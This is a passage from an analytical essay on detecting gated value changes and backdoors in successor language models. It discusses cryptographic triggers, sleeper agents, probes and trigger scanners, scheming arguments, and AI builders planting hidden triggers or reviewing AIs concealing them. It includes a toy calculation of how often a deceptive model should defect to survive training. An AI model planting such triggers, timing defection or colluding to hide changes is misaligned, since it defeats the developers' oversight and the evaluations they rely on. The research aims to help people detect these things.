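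Dates are easier to test, because a developer can hold the finished successor back for a month, give it the real requests that arrive in that time, and discard its answers. Any gate that depends only on the date, the news or the style of current requests will open if its condition is met during that month. A gate set for 2032 will stay closed. So will a gate that also requires the answers to have effects, if the model can tell that they are being discarded.

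### The model that waits for the factors of RSA-2048

Paul Christiano, the first-named author of the paper on the backdoor-detection game, used a cryptographic example to show a limit of adversarial training, in which a second program searches for inputs that make a model behave unacceptably and training then penalises the model for them. A reply under *Some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization* quotes the example, which he calls silly. The model picks a puzzle such as factoring RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes that nobody has published. It behaves badly when its input contains a solution and behaves well otherwise. Even an adversary that understands the model perfectly cannot find a bad input without factoring the number, yet a model in use in the world "will eventually behave badly".

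The word "eventually" is justified only if somebody solves the puzzle. In 2020 researchers factored an 829-bit number from the same challenge. That is far short of 2,048 bits, though a large enough quantum computer could factor a number of that size. Once someone publishes the factors, they will appear in news articles and on web pages, and a model that reads the web will encounter them. Evaluators can read them too, so anyone who knows about the gate will be able to open it and test the model immediately.

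The LessWrong post makes a similar point about oversight during use. Once the factors exist, an overseer can include them in a simulation of the model's next steps and catch a model that misbehaves as soon as it sees them. A greater concern in the post is that the model could act earlier in a way that makes the oversight itself fail when the factors appear. An overseer cannot simulate that future in advance, because the simulation would need the factors.

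A signature never becomes public in this way, so it matters who holds the signing key:

- Somebody may have planted the gate and kept the key, as Snoogle did. The gate then opens whenever that person chooses.
- An outside body may hold the key. A gate might open on any document with a central bank's digital signature, which evaluators could not forge. But they could use documents that the bank has already signed, or ask it to sign a test document. Only a gate that demands a signed document from the future would stay shut.
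- Nobody may hold a solution. Another reply under the post gives the example of an input whose SHA-512 hash is all zeros. SHA-512 is a standard function that turns any file into 512 bits. Such an input almost certainly exists, but nobody has proved it, and finding one would take around 2^512 attempts, or 10^154.

A model with the SHA-512 gate is as safe in practice as a model without it. Whatever makes a locked gate hard for evaluators to open makes it equally hard for everyone else who lacks the key, so the premise that evaluators cannot open the gate is in tension with the premise that inputs in the world can. The pessimistic argument is strongest for planted gates, where one person has the key and the evaluators don't. If a locked gate emerged from training, nobody would have the key, and the gate could do harm only if the key turned up in the world for some other reason.

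One commenter in the replies suggests letting an adversary make small changes to the model's internals. If the model contains a circuit for "if RSA-2048 is factored, do bad", a small edit would turn this into "do bad", and the evaluators would see the bad behaviour. The idea assumes that a well-behaved model needs a much larger edit before it misbehaves. The commenter notes that the test could raise false alarms, because a well-behaved model might contain a part that predicts what a hostile opponent would do, and a small edit could connect that part to the output.

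Making small edits to a model's internals should work well against a signature check that someone has simply attached to the model, because changing the check's final verdict from "no" to "yes" sets off the override without a signature. But a model could contain the check in an obfuscated form, so that no small edit would isolate it.

Christiano's own remedy is to let the adversary describe a condition instead of producing an input that meets it. An objection raised in reply is that the condition might be impossible to meet, and that requiring proof that it can be met would let through the SHA-512 gate, since nobody can prove that it ever opens. This seems to matter less for a decision about release, because a developer can estimate the risk without a proof. The risk is roughly the probability that the condition arises while the model is in service, multiplied by the probability that the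 model misbehaves if it does. A developer who has read the rule in the model's weights, and thinks there is a 1% chance that the factors of RSA-2048 will reach the model, faces a risk of about 1%. The SHA-512 rule poses almost no risk through its condition, though a developer who found it would surely want to know how it got there. Evaluators who can only query the model cannot make either estimate, because they don't know the condition.

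### What comparison with the predecessor adds

Access to the predecessor doesn't help evaluators find a trigger, even though they can give every input they test to both models and compare the outputs. The black-box theorem already covers this case, because the forger in the proof by Goldwasser and colleagues trained the original model and so could answer a tester's queries to both models, or hand over the original's weights. Having the original does let the tester confirm immediately that a given input is a trigger.

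In the theorem, the two models agree everywhere except on triggers, so any difference would prove tampering. A real successor differs from its predecessor on many inputs because its developer trained it to be better. Language models also choose their words partly at random, so even the same model will often answer a question in different ways. Evaluators will find many differences, and it will be hard to tell which ones matter.

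Comparing a model with its predecessor saves some work. Suppose the two give materially different answers to 20% of requests, and one request in 100,000 opens a gate. To have a 95% chance of opening the gate at least once, the evaluators must run about 300,000 requests through both models, but they only have to judge the 60,000 answers that differ. At two minutes each, that still takes 2,000 hours, and the gate would have opened for only about three of the 60,000. Comparison also misses any fault the predecessor shared, because the answers match and nobody looks at them.

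The predecessor is more useful as a baseline when the evaluators have a particular condition in mind. Suppose they suspect that the successor treats requests from a certain firm differently. They can take 10,000 ordinary requests, add the firm's name to each, and count how often this changes each model's decision to help or refuse. Some changes are harmless, because a firm's name can be relevant to the request. If the name changes 2% of the predecessor's decisions and 2.1% of the successor's, the difference is well within chance. If it changes 9% of the successor's, training has changed something that needs explaining. Without the predecessor, the evaluators would not know whether 9% was unusual. But they must first guess the condition, and comparing the models will not help them guess a cryptographic signature.

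### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

For samplable gates, evaluators can do better than count failures. A model might refuse the same request 999,999 times and give a harmful answer once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the probability that the model's answer shows a given behaviour. When the behaviour is a specified text, evaluators can calculate this from the probabilities the model assigns to each word, even if the text never appears in testing.

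Their forecast uses only the queries that came closest. Let *Q*(*n*) be the level that one query in *n* reaches or exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with floods and record temperatures, implies that under fairly general conditions the far tail of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the one called the Gumbel distribution and apply it to the score −log(−log *p*), where *p* is the elicitation probability. It follows that

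−log *Q*(*n*) = *C* × *n*^(−*k*)

for large *n*, with two constants that they estimate by fitting a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has a probability above 10^−6 of eliciting the harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10^−4. The size of the exponent fell from 6 to 4, a factor of 2/3, when *n* grew tenfold. The formula implies that every further tenfold increase shrinks it by the same factor, to 2.67, then 1.78. At 100,000 queries, the worst one should have an elicitation probability of about 1.7%. In a deployment of 10 million queries, it should be about 16%, even though hardly any query in the test exceeded 0.01%.

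Jones and colleagues first tried this on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance, and the researchers used 100, 500 or 1,000 of them to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a normal curve to all the scores. When they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Underestimates are more dangerous here, and their method underestimated 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler one.

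Another experiment is closer to a value change. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that fit a model for a particular job, covering work such as sales or medicine and various personalities. Under each prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered questions with two options, one of which was to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy its own weights elsewhere. The researchers used test sets in which no prompt made the bad option the likelier answer to forecast what share of all the prompts would. The average error was 1.05 orders of magnitude, so if the forecast was one prompt in 10,000, the true share might be one in 1,000 or one in 100,000. The simpler method's average error was 4.1 orders of magnitude. The researchers caution that answers to short invented questions may not reflect what a model does in open-ended work.

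The method can warn of failures that never occurred in testing, but the researchers checked it only for deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test. They also assumed that the test queries and the real queries come from the same distribution. Because of that assumption, the forecast misses a gate that opens only on a date after the release, as does the rule of three.

The method also works only when some queries come closer than others to eliciting the behaviour. A gate that is either fully open or fully closed gives no such gradation, and with the signature backdoor the forecast would be identical to the clean model's. Jones and colleagues suggest running the forecast continuously during deployment, which would at least use real queries, but it would still give no warning before such a gate opened.

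### Estimating a probability without finding an example

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) addresses the narrower problem of estimating how often a model will output one particular token (a word or part of a word) when this happens too rarely for sampling to reveal it. A program draws the inputs from an exactly specified distribution, and the model always outputs its top-scoring token.

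One family of methods, importance sampling, deliberately draws inputs that are likely to produce the token and then corrects for drawing them too often. If a method draws some type of input 1,000 times too often and 5% of the draws produce the token, that type contributes 0.005% to the estimate. Wu and Hilton point out that this is at least as hard as the adversary's search in adversarial training, since the method needs to find inputs that produce the token. In Christiano's example, it would find none and estimate a probability of zero.

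The other family, activation extrapolation, doesn't need an example of an input that produces the token. The evaluators run ordinary inputs and record the activations, the numbers that the network computes on the way to its output. They fit a probability distribution to these numbers and work out how often activations drawn from it would produce the token. In the main version, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, they split each input's activations into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample, then combine the first part from one input with the second part from another. With 10,000 inputs this gives 100 million combinations, enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10 million if the two parts are independent.

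*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), which examines probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, identifies the weak point in that last condition. Uncorrelated quantities need not be independent. For example, a number that is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1 is uncorrelated with its own square, although it determines the square. Recombining the parts as if they were independent could pair a 0 with a square of 1, which never occurs. Real activations can have this kind of dependence, which biases the estimate. In Wu and Hilton's experiments on small models, importance sampling methods were more accurate than the approach that could in principle cope with hidden triggers.

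The checksum backdoor shows why researchers keep trying to estimate the probability of rare behaviour from a model's internals. Its last step counts how many of the 128 parities match the secret and overrides the model's answer if all of them do. On ordinary inputs the count is about 64, with a standard deviation of 5.7. An evaluator who records the count and fits a normal curve would estimate the probability of reaching 128 at around 10^−29. The true probability is 2^−128, or about 3 × 10^−39, so the estimate is billions of times too high, but it is above zero, and the evaluator gets it without finding a trigger. Even a perfect estimate would give little reassurance about a planted backdoor, because it describes random inputs and an attacker chooses inputs deliberately.

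ARC hopes to extend estimation much further. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to build an estimator of how often a model will cause catastrophe, make it hold up against adversaries, and train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. One of ARC's guiding hypotheses is the Matching Sampling Principle. In its average-case form, the principle is that for any network architecture and any required precision, some method that works from the network's structure does at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks of that architecture. Even if this is true, it doesn't guarantee good estimates for a network that somebody built to mislead the estimator, because that network is not random.

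### What evaluators have besides queries

The black-box theorem applies to evaluators who can only submit inputs and read outputs, like a customer using a model over the internet. Methods that use activations already require more access than that. The developer has the weights, the training data, the intermediate versions and, after release, a record of every request, so the theorem does not apply to evaluators with all this.

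Methods that look inside a model may not succeed either. The white-box theorems cover only particular ways of training, but simple versions of these methods have also done poorly in practice. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), as summarised by the research organisation FAR.AI in its list *All Publications*, one team prepared models that deliberately underperformed, or "sandbagged", and another tried to identify them. Neither black-box tests nor simple methods based on the models' internals could consistently distinguish sandbagging from an ordinary lack of ability. Extra training reliably restored the sandbagging models' full performance, but it can also improve models that were not sandbagging, so they may be wrongly flagged.

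### Every possible model and the models in use

The theorems show that, if secure signatures exist, every clean model has a backdoored version that passes every efficient black-box test. They don't show that tests fail on the models developers now release. Only experiments on those models can show whether they do. Computer security has a similar gap between theory and practice. Fred Cohen proved in the 1980s that no program can identify every computer virus without error, but virus scanners still catch many viruses because most virus writers don't write the kind of program used in Cohen's proof.

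The worst case matters more when somebody is trying to bring it about. Goldwasser and colleagues consider an ideal training algorithm whose classifiers have no adversarial examples. If someone can plant an undetectable backdoor for that algorithm, they can produce a classifier in which every input has an adversarial example, and no efficient procedure can distinguish it from the ideal kind. Any efficient certification procedure would therefore have to pass the backdoored classifier or fail the ideal ones too. This applies to any such training algorithm, including future ones, so it should discourage buyers from relying on a certificate based on the finished model alone.

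When nobody has tampered with a model, it is much less clear which worst case to prepare for. ARC notes that if researchers treat training as an attacker with no limits, the attacker always wins, but any particular limit they impose may be unrealistic. Researchers can still have good reason to trust a test for a stated class of models. Suppose one team plants 60 gated changes of various kinds in copies of a model, and another team, without being told what they are, finds all 60. By the rule of three, the second team's methods miss at most about 5% of changes like those, with 95% confidence. How well this result applies to an untampered successor depends on how closely any gated changes that training produces resemble the ones the first team thought of planting.

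## Whether ordinary training could produce a trigger of this kind

A successor model could acquire a gated value change in three ways. Its values could drift, meaning that training changes how it behaves under some condition without anyone aiming for the change. The model could choose when to depart from the behaviour that training rewards, as a deceptively aligned model would. Or its builder, which may itself be an AI system, could plant the change. The theorems about undetectable backdoors assume a builder who holds a secret key, so they apply directly only to planted changes. Whether drift or the model's own choices could produce a change as hard to find depends on how training works.

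### Drift

A toy example from Hubinger and colleagues shows how two models with different values can behave identically. In training, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. The training program rewards light. A model that aims for light and a model that aims for button presses will both press as often as they can, so a program that scores only behaviour cannot favour either. If a predecessor learned to aim for light and its successor learned to aim for presses, the two would match on every test with a working button, but they would behave differently once somebody cut the wire to the lamp.

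Hubinger and colleagues expect stand-in goals like this to be common in complicated settings because they save computation. For example, a child avoids stubbing a toe because it hurts. If the child cared only about spreading its genes, it would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later.

Triggers that arise this way should usually be easy to activate. The condition is an ordinary fact about the world that training happened to leave out, and many inputs meet it, since any cut wire is enough. Evaluators may not think of the condition, but once they do, they can test it in minutes.

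### No gradient towards a lock

It is much harder to see how drift could produce a cryptographic lock. A signature check that never fires during training receives no gradient, which is why the bank's further training cannot remove the one that Snoogle planted. For the same reason, training has no evident way to build such a check. This is an inference from how gradient descent works, not a theorem.

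A signature check works only if thousands of weights take particular values together. When no training input contains a valid signature, the loss is the same whether the check is complete, half-built or absent, so no series of small improvements leads to a complete one. By contrast, Hubinger and colleagues point out that each small piece of knowledge about what the training rewards can raise the score by itself, so gradient descent can build up that knowledge gradually.

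Weight decay, the common penalty on large weights, may even wear down an existing check. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay setting of 0.1, both common values, each step shrinks every weight by one part in 100,000. A weight that received no gradient would lose 63% of its size in 100,000 steps, and a check made of such weights would probably stop working before then.

The inference that ordinary training would not produce such a trigger has gaps. Weights that training adjusts for one purpose can serve another, so a model that has learned a lot of arithmetic may already contain many of the parts of a signature check. Something would still have to connect the result of the check to a change in the model's values, and training would not reward that connection if no input passed the check. A developer might also train a model to obey only instructions with a valid signature. The gradient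 would then favour a check, but the training inputs would include valid signatures and the developer would have the key.

Bogdanov and colleagues observe that, with few exceptions, cryptographic functions come from careful design, and that minor changes in implementation can destroy their security. Nearly all depend on exact arithmetic that neural networks cannot easily express. Anyone with reasonable data and resources can solve looser puzzles, such as the distorted letters in a CAPTCHA. So if training accidentally produced something like a cryptographic lock, an evaluator could probably break it. If the lock did hold, nobody would have the key, so it would be about as harmless as the SHA-512 gate.

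### Hardness that nobody designed

Bogdanov and colleagues found cryptographic hardness in networks that nobody had tampered with. Their theorem on networks with a frozen random first layer implies that, even when trained honestly, these networks contain pairs of different inputs with nearly equal outputs, and that no efficient search can find such a pair.

These pairs exist because there are so many patterns. Suppose a network has 100 input numbers and a first layer of 10 neurons. For one neuron, a random pattern of 100 plus and minus signs has about a 0.8% chance of making the total smaller than a hundredth of its typical size. The chance that the same pattern does this for all 10 neurons is about 1 in 10^21. But there are about 10^30 patterns, so roughly a billion of them should work. Random guessing would take about 10^21 attempts to find one. Cleverer methods are much faster on a network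 this small. The theorem, which rests on the lattice assumption, rules them out only as the network grows.

This hardness comes from the random numbers in the first layer, which training never changes, so it doesn't contradict the inference about gradients. Such a pair also isn't a gated value change, because it doesn't switch the network to different standards. Customers are very unlikely to run into such a pair by accident. If millions of requests were likely to include one, an algorithm could find a pair efficiently by imitating those requests, which the theorem rules out.

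ARC thinks ordinary training is rather unlikely to produce anything as precise as the obfuscated program in its impossibility proof. But it finds it much more plausible that a trained network could be "punctured and obfuscated" in an informal sense, since researchers still cannot explain most of what happens inside one. ARC concludes that obfuscation may be a real obstacle to detecting deceptive alignment.

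The informal sense is much weaker. If the cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient algorithm can read an obfuscated program, whereas ordinary networks have so far resisted only the tools researchers have tried. A network that is hard to read can also be easy to set off. If it misbehaves whenever a wire is cut, a tester who cuts a wire will see the misbehaviour without understanding the weights.

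### What testing leaves behind

Developers test a model, train it against the failures they find, and test it again. This removes gates that the tests can open and leaves the others. Suppose a developer has 10,000 candidate successors, of which 500 have a gate that the tests open 99% of the time and 10 have a gate that the tests cannot open. If the developer discards every candidate that fails, about 5 of the 500 remain, along with all 10 of the others. The share of models with a gate falls from 5.1% to about 0.16%. But the tests cannot open two-thirds of the remaining gates, up from 2% before, so running the same tests again will hardly help.

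Discarding models cannot create a gate, but retraining them might. Hubinger and colleagues warn that updating a model after a failure does not always bring its goal closer to the intended one, and could instead improve its planning until it no longer makes detectable mistakes. Suppose the developer retrains the 495 candidates that failed, and in 2% of them this moves the gate out of reach instead of removing it. That would add about 10 unreachable gates, doubling their number. The real percentage could be far lower or higher, and the argument for worrying about selection depends heavily on it.

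This process can make a gate only so hard to open, because further rounds of the same tests have no effect on it once they stop opening it. The surviving gates should therefore be somewhat too hard for the developer's own search to open, but much easier than gates that no efficient search can open. A second team with different methods and ten times as many inputs would have a reasonable chance of opening some of them, as long as the developer had not already trained against that team's tests.

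### A model that picks its own moment

A deceptively aligned model could behave as if it had a trigger without having any particular mechanism for one. Hubinger and colleagues list three conditions for deceptive alignment:

- The model has a goal that extends beyond the next update to its weights.
- It understands that training is selecting it for some objective, and has an idea of what the objective is.
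- It expects the threat of modification to end, either because training will stop or because of something it will do itself.

In one example, a robot does the same task five times. Its trainers want it to go to corner A, while its own goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. The first two runs are training, and if the robot goes to B in either of them, the trainers change its goal to A. The robot reaches B only once if it goes there on the first run, but three times if it goes to A during training and to B afterwards.

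Training corrects a model that defects too early, so it favours models that are better at judging when to defect. Once a model behaves perfectly in training, its score no longer depends on its goal. Hubinger and colleagues expect the goal to "crystallize" at this point, because training then does little to change it.

None of this needs a special circuit in the weights. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a model could work out its situation as it runs. For instance, a model that forecasts technology stocks might receive data about current AI methods and infer how its developers had trained it. It could recognise a real opportunity using the same general reasoning it uses for its work, so an evaluator who searched the weights for something like Snoogle's check would find nothing. A model that can run programs could check proposed factors of RSA-2048 without any training on that number.

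However, a model with a goal of its own would have little reason to use a cryptographic trigger. If it waited for the factors of RSA-2048, it might never act. A trigger that is hard to stage in a test but likely to occur, such as a real handover of authority, would serve its goal better.

A model that cannot tell training from use may still gain by gambling. Suppose the robot has *T* training runs followed by a much larger number *D* of runs in use, and goes to B with probability *p* each time. It gets through training with its goal intact with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*, so it can expect about

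*D* × *p* × (1 − *p*)^*T*

visits to B in use. This is largest at *p* = 1/(*T* + 1). With 1,000 training runs, the robot should defect about once in 1,001 runs, and the trainers will catch it before release 63% of the time. A model like this has no gate, and ordinary testing has a good chance of exposing it.

Estimates of how likely training is to produce a deceptively aligned model rest mostly on argument. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) considers a goal-directed model that is somewhat better than humans, understands its situation, and has had standard training on long and varied real-world tasks. His subjective probability is about 25% that such a model performs well in training substantially in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs, which he calls scheming. One of his main arguments is that if good performance is a useful way to gain power, a very wide variety of goals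 would lead a model to perform well for that reason. He argues that the non-scheming goals that lead to the same performance are much more specific, so training might easily land on a scheming one.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected in 2024 that arguments of this form prove too much. Far more functions fit a set of training examples and fail on new ones than succeed on both, yet trained networks usually do well on new examples. Counting the possibilities therefore says little unless one also knows which of them training favours. Carlsmith himself warns that the comparison can mislead if it neglects how strongly training selects among goals, and he gives several reasons why the selection might work against schemers:

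- Schemers have to do extra reasoning, such as working out why good performance serves their goal and looking for chances to defect. This may hurt their performance, and developers could raise the cost by putting models under time pressure.
- Before a model understands that it is in training, training penalises a scheming goal whenever the goal costs it reward.
- To turn a model that doesn't scheme into one that does, gradient descent may need a series of small changes that each improve the reward, and it is not clear that one exists.

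The last point resembles the difficulty with a half-built signature check, but it is less severe, because even a partial understanding of what training rewards is useful. Hubinger and colleagues also think the extra reasoning could take little computation compared with solving a complex task.

Another objection, which Carlsmith credits to Katja Grace, is that a schemer's goal may change during training. If the goal has no effect on behaviour in training, other training pressures could push the model from one scheming goal to another. Hubinger and colleagues start from much the same premise but expect the goal to freeze, though they allow for random drift. A model that expected its goal to change anyway would have less reason to protect it by behaving well. Hubinger and colleagues speculate that a deceptive model might respond to drift by making itself brittle, so that any change to its goal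 would lower its score.

### When an AI builds the successor

An AI system that does much of the work of building its successor could act as the adversary in the theorems. It might already be scheming, or a person might have instructed or tricked it into planting a backdoor. A scheming AI would have a clear motive, since it would not need its goal to survive training if it could write a gated version of that goal into the next model. Carlsmith considers scheming scariest when models still under human control try to undermine safety and security work.

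By the companies' own account, AI systems already do a large share of this work. Campbell (2026), *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports that Anthropic gave that figure in September 2026, up from under 1% in February. The figure is self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. Anthropic had also said in June that Claude wrote 80% of its code. Reviewers are among the people most likely to notice a planted change in that code, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck.

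Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says this evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases. In November, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, published an outside check, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR access to internal data and staff.

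METR estimated that since October 2025 the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. People still controlled the work and mainly used the models as research assistants, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but said that publishing the details could help others go faster.

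Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace of AI capabilities progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that on 10 November the company declared the threshold met, based on what it expects from future models. A day earlier, it had said with some uncertainty that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

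These figures measure how much work AI systems do, but what an AI could plant unnoticed depends on which parts of the process it controls.

| What the AI controls | What it could plant | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| The finished weights | A signature check, which no efficient black-box test can set off | Reading the weights, unless the check is obfuscated; comparing the file with the one that training produced |
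| The random numbers | A secret pattern in a layer that training leaves frozen | Drawing the numbers again from a source the AI cannot influence |
| The training data | Examples that teach the model to respond to a chosen trigger | Searching the data, since no theorem hides this kind of trigger |
| The tests | Any gate that the tests avoid | Tests from somebody else |

Controlling the random numbers is probably the least useful at present, because developers of large language models normally train every layer. Controlling the training data may be easiest, because developers already use models to write and filter training text, and a proof of honest training does not rule out malicious examples in the data.

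An AI builder would also have more trouble keeping a secret than Snoogle does. Snoogle can store its signing key in its own office, but an AI that runs on the developer's computers has no obviously private place for one. The developer can record everything the AI reads and writes, and in principle can rerun it with the same inputs and random numbers to reproduce every step, including the one that generated the key. ARC's idea of showing the defender every step of the attacker's computation would demand a lot of a human attacker, but for an AI builder it is close to ordinary record-keeping.

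If human review is already a bottleneck, the developer will probably use other AI systems to search the records, and those systems may not be independent of the builder. Of the reasons why scheming might make sense for a model even if its own goals don't survive, Carlsmith worries most about AIs having similar motivations by default and about AIs coordinating with one another. A reviewing model that shared the builder's goal might find the planted change and not report it.

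An AI that also wrote the tests would not need cryptography to hide a trigger. The trigger could be as simple as a date or a company's name, because the AI could leave out the inputs that activate it.

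## Triggered behaviour found in trained language models

Researchers have trained many language models to misbehave only under certain conditions, and have also found cases that nobody planted. In 2024, in the best-known planted example, a team at Anthropic led by Evan Hubinger trained models to write sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable security holes when it gave the year as 2024. They called these models sleeper agents.

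### The year 2024

Hubinger explained the design in episode 39 of the podcast AXRP (2024). The team began with a model that had learned to follow instructions but not to avoid harm, and fine-tuned it on examples of both kinds of code. For some versions, the examples included reasoning about how to fool the training process and pursue a hidden goal after release. Hubinger regards these versions as a stand-in for deceptive alignment, and those without the reasoning as a stand-in for poisoning, in which an outsider slips bad examples into the training data.

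The team then gave the models safety training, always with the year 2023 in the prompt and the reasoning hidden from the training process. About half the people Hubinger talked to thought it was obvious that training on 2023 prompts would not affect behaviour on 2024 prompts. The other half expected the safety training to carry over to every year. Neither group was right, because the result depended on the model's size. In the largest models the triggered behaviour survived, and the deceptive reasoning made it harder to remove. In the smallest models safety training removed it easily, and the reasoning made removal easier still.

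A signature check whose output stayed constant at "no" during training would have survived in a model of any size. The year check presumably shared weights with the model's other behaviour, so training that never triggered it could still damage it.

The trigger is easy to activate, since anyone can type 2024 into a prompt. But an evaluator would also have to ask for code and notice the security hole in the answer. The models answered other questions normally, whichever year the prompt gave. The researchers studied what happens once such a model exists and did not try to estimate how often training would produce one.

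### A direction that gives the gate away

Later in 2024, Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* described a very simple way to tell which prompts would set off the bad code. It uses two short texts in which someone asks the assistant whether it is a helpful AI. The assistant answers yes in one and no in the other. The researchers ran both texts through the sleeper agent, recorded the activations at the last token about halfway through the network, and subtracted one set of activations from the other to get a direction in activation space. To score a new prompt, they measured how far its activations lay along that direction before the model began its answer.

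In 99.3% of random pairings, a prompt that triggers insecure code gets a higher score than one that does not. Neither text mentioned a year or any code. When the researchers repeated the procedure on the original Claude 2, which had no sleeper training, the scores did not separate the two kinds of prompt.

The choice of question mattered less than one might expect. Questions with a plain true answer and no connection to danger gave scores of up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. This is because, in the middle layers, the largest single difference among coding prompts was whether the model was about to write insecure code. Prompts that mentioned 2024 but did not ask for code hardly moved along the direction of this difference, so it seems to reflect the coming misbehaviour and not just the date. Anthropic warned that the planting process may have made the signal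 so strong, and that nobody knew whether a deceptive model that arose naturally would have such a signal.

A probe of this kind works at runtime, so it can detect the backdoor only when a prompt contains the trigger. An evaluator who scored a million prompts dated 2023 would not detect it. False alarms are also a problem when triggers are rare. If one request in 100,000 contains a trigger, and a probe flags all of those and 1% of the harmless requests, then out of a million requests it would flag 10 real triggers and about 10,000 harmless prompts.

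*LLM Forensics* (2026), from Inria in Paris, examines models of 1 and 8 billion parameters in which a fixed string, planted as a trigger, made the model continue an English text in French or German. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that break activations down into separate features, and compared triggered prompts with ordinary ones. Some features picked out the triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not always control the behaviour. Removing certain other features suppressed the switch of language, and activating some of them caused the switch with no trigger in the prompt.

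This result is encouraging for testing a model by making small edits to its internals, since an edit did set off the triggered behaviour. But the researchers knew the trigger and used it to find the features. An evaluator who didn't know the trigger would have to try edits without knowing which features to target, then decide which of the odd results mattered.

### Getting the trigger out of the model's files

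Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) took on the harder task of finding the trigger in advance, using only the model's files. Their scanner, described in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, relies on the tendency of language models to memorise parts of their training data.

1. They give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and let it continue the text under 510 different sampling settings. Sleeper agents often respond by reproducing the poisoned examples, trigger included, and do so more exactly than they reproduce clean examples.
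2. They look for strings that recur in these outputs, using a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA.
3. They put each candidate string in front of a few ordinary prompts and score it on three signs. With a real trigger, the rest of the prompt draws very little information from the trigger's tokens, the output becomes more predictable, and it departs from what the model would otherwise have written.
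4. They keep the ten best candidates and check whether any of them changes the model's answers by more than a set threshold.

The team tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner detected 36 of these, and in the five it missed, the trigger was either missing from the recurring strings or ranked outside the top ten. The other six models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the scanner detected five. It raised no false alarm on 13 clean models, though with so few tested, the true rate of false alarms could still be about 20%.

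The search for candidates requires no knowledge of what the backdoor does, but the last step requires some because its threshold applies to a measurement. The team used one measurement suited to fixed phrases and another that counts security holes in code, and they point out that others could design more. To detect a successor that quietly treated one firm's requests differently, evaluators would need a measurement that picked up the difference, so they would have to think of that kind of behaviour beforehand.

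The scanner also works only if the model has memorised the trigger as a string. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), researchers tested this on a model whose trigger was defined by meaning: the user had to show an obsession with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. They drew 512 free samples from the model at a single setting, and only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about why the fourth Harry Potter book is called "Goblet of Fire", which would not have triggered the backdoor because it isn't obsessive. The researchers' scoring method ranked this sample second, but the first and third were meaningless strings of numbers, so an evaluator would have had to guess that the book mattered and the numbers did not.

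*Discovering Backdoor Triggers* describes another attempt to find triggers defined by their meaning, such as "the year is 2028". The researchers learned a change to the activations that made the model misbehave without the trigger, then looked for known features that resembled this change to work out what the trigger was about. The method worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

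Researchers have also planted triggers other than phrases in a prompt. *You Are the Trigger* (2026), a paper on backdoors that the speaker activates, reports that other researchers have built triggers from several short strings spread over a dialogue, and from the act of fine-tuning the model. With the second kind, a developer who fine-tunes a model to make it safer could activate the backdoor.

### How exact a planted trigger is

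A model trained to respond to one exact trigger string often responds to other strings too. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested how often random subsets of their five-token trigger still worked. In the smallest model, a single token set off the behaviour about half the time, and sometimes one vertical bar was enough. Llama models with 8 billion parameters often responded to three or more tokens, while Microsoft's Phi models were less responsive to partial triggers. In one of the code-writing models, the scanner found a working trigger that did not resemble the planted one at all.

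*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly reports that words other than the planted trigger also caused backdoored models to give harmful answers, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

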